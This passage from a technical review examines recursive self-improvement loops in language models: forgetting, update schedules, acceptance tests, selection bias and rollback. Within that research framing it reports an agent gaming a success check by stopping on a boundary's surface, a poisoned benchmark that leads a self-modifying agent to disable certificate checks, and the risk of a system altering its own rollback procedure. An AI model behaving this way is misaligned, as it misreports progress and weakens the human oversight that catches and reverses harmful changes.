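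Weight penalties need no old examples during the new training. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a charge for moving the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks:

loss = loss on the new task + (c/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value after the old task, and c is the strength of the penalty. F_i is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's answers on the old task depend on that weight. If c is 1 and two weights have F values of 100 and 1, moving each by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5 for the first and 0.005 for the second. Training will therefore change the second weight rather than the first where it can.

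The formula treats the old loss as a simple bowl around the old weights. *TSRL* (2026) uses the same approximation to argue that training should avoid the directions in which the bowl is steep. The approximation becomes less accurate as the weights move further away. In the 2025 image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes measured with the Fisher information explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence. The penalty is therefore imprecise, though it may still be useful. Each new task also adds to the weights that the penalty restrains, so over a long series of tasks it protects stability by reducing plasticity.

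Replay and weight penalties protect only tasks the system has already been trained on. They cannot prevent interference with future tasks, because nobody yet has examples of those tasks or knows which weights they will need.

Separate modules avoid both forgetting and interference. The base model stays frozen and each task gets its own small set of extra weights, called an adapter, so training on one task cannot overwrite what was learned for another. However, the number of adapters grows with the number of tasks, and tasks that could have helped each other no longer do. Kim and colleagues also point out that a network whose internal representations never change has no plasticity at that level, so everything new has to fit into the adapters.

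A system with separate modules also has to choose the right one for each request. ReasoningBank, which keeps separate lessons in the harness, has the same problem. Its similarity search confused BFCL-Miss with BFCL-Base about half the time. To choose correctly, a system would have to detect that the request is missing a detail, which is most of what the agent was supposed to learn from BFCL-Miss.

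## How fast to update, and which changes to keep

Replay and weight penalties limit forgetting, but someone still has to decide how far each update should move a system and whether to keep the result. The first decision involves several settings, and a loop can be too fast on one and too slow on another.

### Settings that control the speed of change

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
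| Step size of each weight update | training ends before the model has learned the task | one batch changes the model more than its examples justify, at the expense of old abilities |
| KL penalty (β) | the model moves to answers on which the reward is wrong | the model hardly learns |
| Examples per round | chance decides what the model learns | each round costs more, and an error common to many examples can take over |
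| Number of rounds | the loop stops before it has made its gains | errors accumulate |
| Judge updates per writer update | the judge meets answers unlike those it learned to assess | scores from different rounds stop being comparable, and the judge can pick up the writer's errors |

The evidence on these settings is uneven. In He and colleagues' experiments, changing the KL penalty or the batch size rarely prevented the eventual decline, and larger sets of problems made collapse more likely. Very small sets carry a different risk because traits can grow by chance, as they did in Roe and colleagues' experiments.

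Even with a large β, which keeps the model close to the reference model within each round, the model can move far over many rounds if each round replaces the reference.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which the judge, a reward model, learns from new feedback between rounds. The policy usually became less prone to exploiting quirks of the reward model with each round, but the performance gains shrank too. New outside feedback kept correcting this judge, while the judge in Meta-Rewarding had no such correction and grew more lenient.

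### A teacher that has seen the solution

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, compared several update schedules directly. Their method resembles the self-distillation of Shenfeld and colleagues, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees a mathematics problem x and writes a solution y. The teacher sees the problem, the beginning of a verified solution g, and then the student's text. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

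minimise the average over t of KL( π(· | x, g, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

Here y₍<t₎ is the student's text before token t. After each step, the updated weights serve as both student and teacher, so the teacher changes too. Over 200 steps with Qwen3-8B, the teacher's probability of ending an answer after a wrong solution fell from 90% to 41%. At points in stored answers where a self-correction began, its probability for the first word of the correction, such as "Wait", rose from 33% to 77%.

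More checking makes answers longer, so the model also tries to shorten each solution without seeing the verified one. It trains on the shortened version only if it is actually shorter and reaches the correct answer. All 14,717 training problems came with verified solutions, so the loop depends on external feedback, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on 120 problems from four mathematics competitions, with 12 attempts at each.

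| Step | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 3,548 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6 | 7,463 |
| 30 | 66.4 | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2 | 20,050 |

The rise was fast. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen at most 480 problems, about 3% of the training set, when it reached 66.4%. It probably learned little new mathematics from them. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and Yin and colleagues trained and tested them with this mode off. The untrained 8B model solved 19.5% of the problems with the mode off and 62.1% with it on. After training, it solved 66.0% with the mode off. Much of the gain may therefore come from recovering a way of reasoning that the model already had.

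### When to stop

Yin and colleagues take the last two rows of the table as a reason to stop early. The 1.2-point drop in average accuracy is weak evidence for stopping. Even if all 1,440 attempts were independent, each average would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and accuracy rose on two of the four competitions. The growth in length is clearer evidence, since 26% more tokens brought no measurable gain in accuracy.

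Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, solved 26.9% of the problems at step 50 and 25.9% at step 100. By step 200 it solved only 1.5% and wrote about 32,000 tokens per answer, close to the limit. Without the short rewrites, the same model fell to 1.5% at step 100, recovered to 21.9% at step 150 and ended at 16.3%. The 8B model stayed between 64.6% and 66.0% from step 100 to step 200, so no single stopping point suits every model.

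Researchers also have to choose the stopping point without using the final test. The main results use the best of up to seven checkpoints, selected on the same competitions used for the final evaluation, which makes the reported scores somewhat too high. Researchers could select the checkpoint on a separate set of problems instead.

### How often to refresh the teacher

The next table compares ways of updating the teacher for the 8B model. With a moving average, the teacher keeps a fixed share of its old weights at each step and takes the rest from the student. The average ages follow from the update rules.

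| Teacher update | Average age of the weights (steps) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the student at every step | 0 | 66.0 |
| Moving average, keeping 30% | 0.4 | 65.4 |
| Moving average, keeping 50% | 1 | 64.5 |
| Moving average, keeping 70% | 2.3 | 65.0 |
| New copy every 10 steps | 4.5 | 63.5 |
| New copy every 20 steps | 9.5 | 63.3 |
| New copy every 30 steps | 14.5 | 60.0 |
| No update | – | 41.0 |

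Each schedule had only one training run, so a difference of a point or two means little. The frozen teacher was clearly worst. With the teacher refreshed every 30 steps, accuracy was still rising at step 200, so a slow refresh may delay some of the gain rather than prevent it.

Yin and colleagues also varied the weight of the teacher's signal tenfold, and accuracy changed by only two points. This doesn't test the step size, because their optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. They did not vary the learning rate of their own method.

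The right update frequency seems to depend on what corrects the judge's errors. Frequent updates probably worked because the teacher always had a verified solution to read. A self-rewarding judge has no such reference, and both CREAM and Temporal Self-Rewarding improved results by keeping an older model for comparison.

### Which measure decides

An acceptance test keeps a proposed change only if some measure improves. The model's own score is the easiest measure to obtain, but it misses every error that the model makes as a writer and also fails to recognize as a judge. For example, a test based on the scores from Zhou's judge would have kept the training that led the model to produce outputs the judge overrated.

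A validation set with known answers for the current task would have revealed this. Changes that score well by luck can still pass, though, and the set can't detect damage to other tasks. Meta-Harness checked its edits this way and still got worse at other tasks.

Held-out tests that include old tasks can catch such damage, provided the loop never uses them to choose between versions. They still miss damage to abilities they don't test, and their grading can be wrong. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues show that if an outside grader shares a fraction λ of the loop's own bias, the measured gain is off by λ times the growth in that bias. If training inflates the judge's scores by 10 points and λ is 0.5, a system that hasn't improved will appear to have gained 5 points.

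They also describe a robotics loop that accepted a change only after replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, the robot never completed its target task. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the boundary's surface.

### How many tasks a small gain requires

A version that solves 65% of tasks in the long run will score higher on some samples and lower on others. With n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.65 × 0.35 / n), or 6.7 percentage points for 50 tasks. If two versions face separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. For a gain of 3 points to equal two standard errors, each version needs

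n = 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 × (2 / 0.03)² ≈ 2,020 tasks

Even then, a true gain of 3 points passes the test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. Raising the chance of passing to 80% requires about 4,100 tasks per version.

A paired test needs far fewer tasks, because both versions attempt the same ones and only tasks with different outcomes affect the measured gain. If the outcomes differ on a share d of tasks and the true gain is Δ, the standard error is √((d − Δ²)/n). With d = 10%, a 3-point gain equals two standard errors at about 440 tasks. The outcomes then differ on about 44 tasks, with the new version succeeding on 29 and the old version on 15.

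*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses a paired test that can stop early to decide whether to accept a change. The test works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. On tasks where the two versions' results differ, the stake grows by half when the new version wins and halves when it loses. The system accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, and each loss takes about 1.7 more wins to make up. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

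### Why the best of many versions looks too good

Testing many versions on the same small set of tasks brings back the selection effect that raised self-bias in the translation experiments. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when none of the proposals is better than the original. With 99 proposals and independent errors, a rule that accepts each proposal that sets a new high score will accept 4.2 of them on average, and the final score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the first. On 50 tasks at 65% accuracy, that is an apparent gain of 17 percentage points.

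Versions that attempt the same tasks share part of their error, so the false gain is usually smaller. If each pair of versions differs on 10% of the tasks, the false gain is about 8 points.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much reusing the same tasks to select changes inflated the scores of Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current version. The loop kept the best proposal whenever it raised the score on the reused tasks. With 16 tasks in that set, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2 also overstated their gains, by up to 26 and 7 points respectively with 16 validation tasks.

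One remedy is to score the first and latest versions on 64 tasks that the loop never uses for selection. This removes the bias on average, but a single estimate can still be off by about 6 points.

### Stricter tests over whole runs

Shawn compared the betting test with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score on 40 reused tasks. The starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, real improvement. The betting test accepted only that removal, while the common rule accepted about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of which brought no improvement on fresh tasks.

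The betting test and the common rule led to the same final accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with 3 billion, the betting test did better on average, but the common rule's results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be chance. With a milder harmful instruction, the betting test gained 14 points and the common rule gained 18. The betting test's guarantee covers one decision at a time, so 100 worthless proposals could lead to about five false acceptances.

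*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to a whole run. Its method, REUSE, hides the test scores from the model that proposes changes and returns only its decision on each change. Later proposals can then depend on the test set only through past decisions, so REUSE divides its permitted error rate among all possible sequences of decisions.

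One experiment tested REUSE on a model that repeatedly revised a classification program, in 30 runs of 200 rounds with 2,000 test examples. A simpler rule, which kept the best of up to eight candidates per round, made 75 false acceptances out of about 390, while REUSE made none. With five times as many examples, the simpler rule still made 71. However, with 2,000 examples, both methods improved the final program by 7.0 points.

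Hu and Tang likewise found that the stricter rules they tested did no better than the common rule over whole runs. This may be because a version accepted by luck has an inflated score, which later proposals must then beat. Strict tests thus give a more trustworthy record of what improved, but not necessarily a better final system. They matter more when a single false acceptance can do lasting harm.

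### Losses behind a rising average

Average performance can rise while performance on one kind of task gets much worse. *SAGE* (2026) therefore gives more weight to a task that a change breaks than to one it repairs. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) requires a minimum average gain and also checks that no category of tasks falls too far below a reference level.

How far a category's score can fall depends on which version the rule compares each change with. Suppose the rule allows a drop of up to 5 points. If it compares each change with the current version, ten accepted changes can lower the score by 50 points without failing a check. If it always compares with the starting version, the total loss can't exceed 5 points plus an allowance for measurement error.

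In a test of these rules, Qwen3-4B edited its own prompt for six kinds of short mathematical task. In 13 of the 30 runs that checked only average accuracy, the model at some point used a prompt that lowered accuracy on at least one kind of task to more than 20 points below its starting level. In one run, average accuracy rose from 39% to 61% while accuracy on geometry fell from 29% to 8%. None of these losses was still visible at the end of the run, so a final test would have missed them.

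None of the 30 runs that used the starting level or the best level so far as the reference had such a loss, and neither did the 15 that used the current version. But those 15 accepted only about four changes each, too few for small losses to build up. In simulations with strongly conflicting tasks, 20% to 58% of runs that used the current version lost a category, compared with under 1% for the other two references.

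This protection reduces progress somewhat. Average accuracy rose by 44 points when the model kept any change that improved the average, by 37 when the reference was the starting level, and by 34 when it was the best level. Full statistical guarantees reduce progress much more. In simulations with 100 tasks per category, a change needed a measured gain of 19 points to pass, and 18,000 runs produced only one accepted change. None of these rules protects behaviour outside the measured categories, so behaviour such as an agent's refusals needs separate tests.

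### How independent the published evidence is

Chen and colleagues examined how often researchers take such precautions. They collected 173 preprints, posted by 17 October 2026, whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant. Of these, 114 presented and tested a working loop, and 90 of the 114 described their own system as recursively self-improving.

A language-model assistant read each full text and proposed codes for its claims and methods. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes came from the assistant. The third reader sided with the person 174 times, so the assistant's remaining codes deserve some suspicion.

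Of the 90 studies, 54 (60%) evaluated the result on tasks not used to choose changes, checkpoints or settings. Among the 22 studies in the human-checked sample, the share was 45%. The smaller sample is less precise, but its codes are more reliable. In 8 of the 90 studies, the main result relied entirely on the signal that guided the loop, and in another 21 it relied partly on that signal.

Only 22% of the 90 studies, and 14% of those in the human-checked sample, tested the results of two or more runs of the full loop. Twenty-six studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had become better, but only four compared earlier and later versions of the procedure from the same starting point with equal resources. The search missed studies that don't use the search phrase, but repeated runs were similarly rare in a separate set of 20 well-known studies.

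### Going back to an earlier version

Returning to an earlier version could often help. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, 78% of agent searches that continued past their best score ended with a lower score. The best score is partly due to luck, so returning to the version that earned it would recover somewhat less than the score suggests.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, restarting each round from the original model was robust but limited how far training could go. Runs with other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting from the original model also worked well in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments.

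Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a harmful change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment in which a poisoned benchmark led a self-modifying agent to add an instruction to skip the security check on website certificates. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Rolling back to a version from before the poisoning would remove the instruction, but only if somebody noticed the problem and had kept that version. Pu and colleagues also warn that a system that can change its own rollback procedure may weaken human control over later updates.

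Less evidence supports checkpoint averaging. The moving-average teachers did about as well as the latest weights, but each average covered only a few steps and guided training instead of becoming the final model. There seem to be no comparable measurements of merging (combining the weights of separately trained versions) in a repeated self-rewarding loop.

No study seems to have varied the step size, KL penalty, examples per round, number of rounds and frequency of judge updates within one such loop. No study seems to have compared early stopping, rollback and averaging on the same failing run, either. The Qwen3-1.7B run that fell to 1.5% would be a good place to start, because a model that small takes little compute to train.
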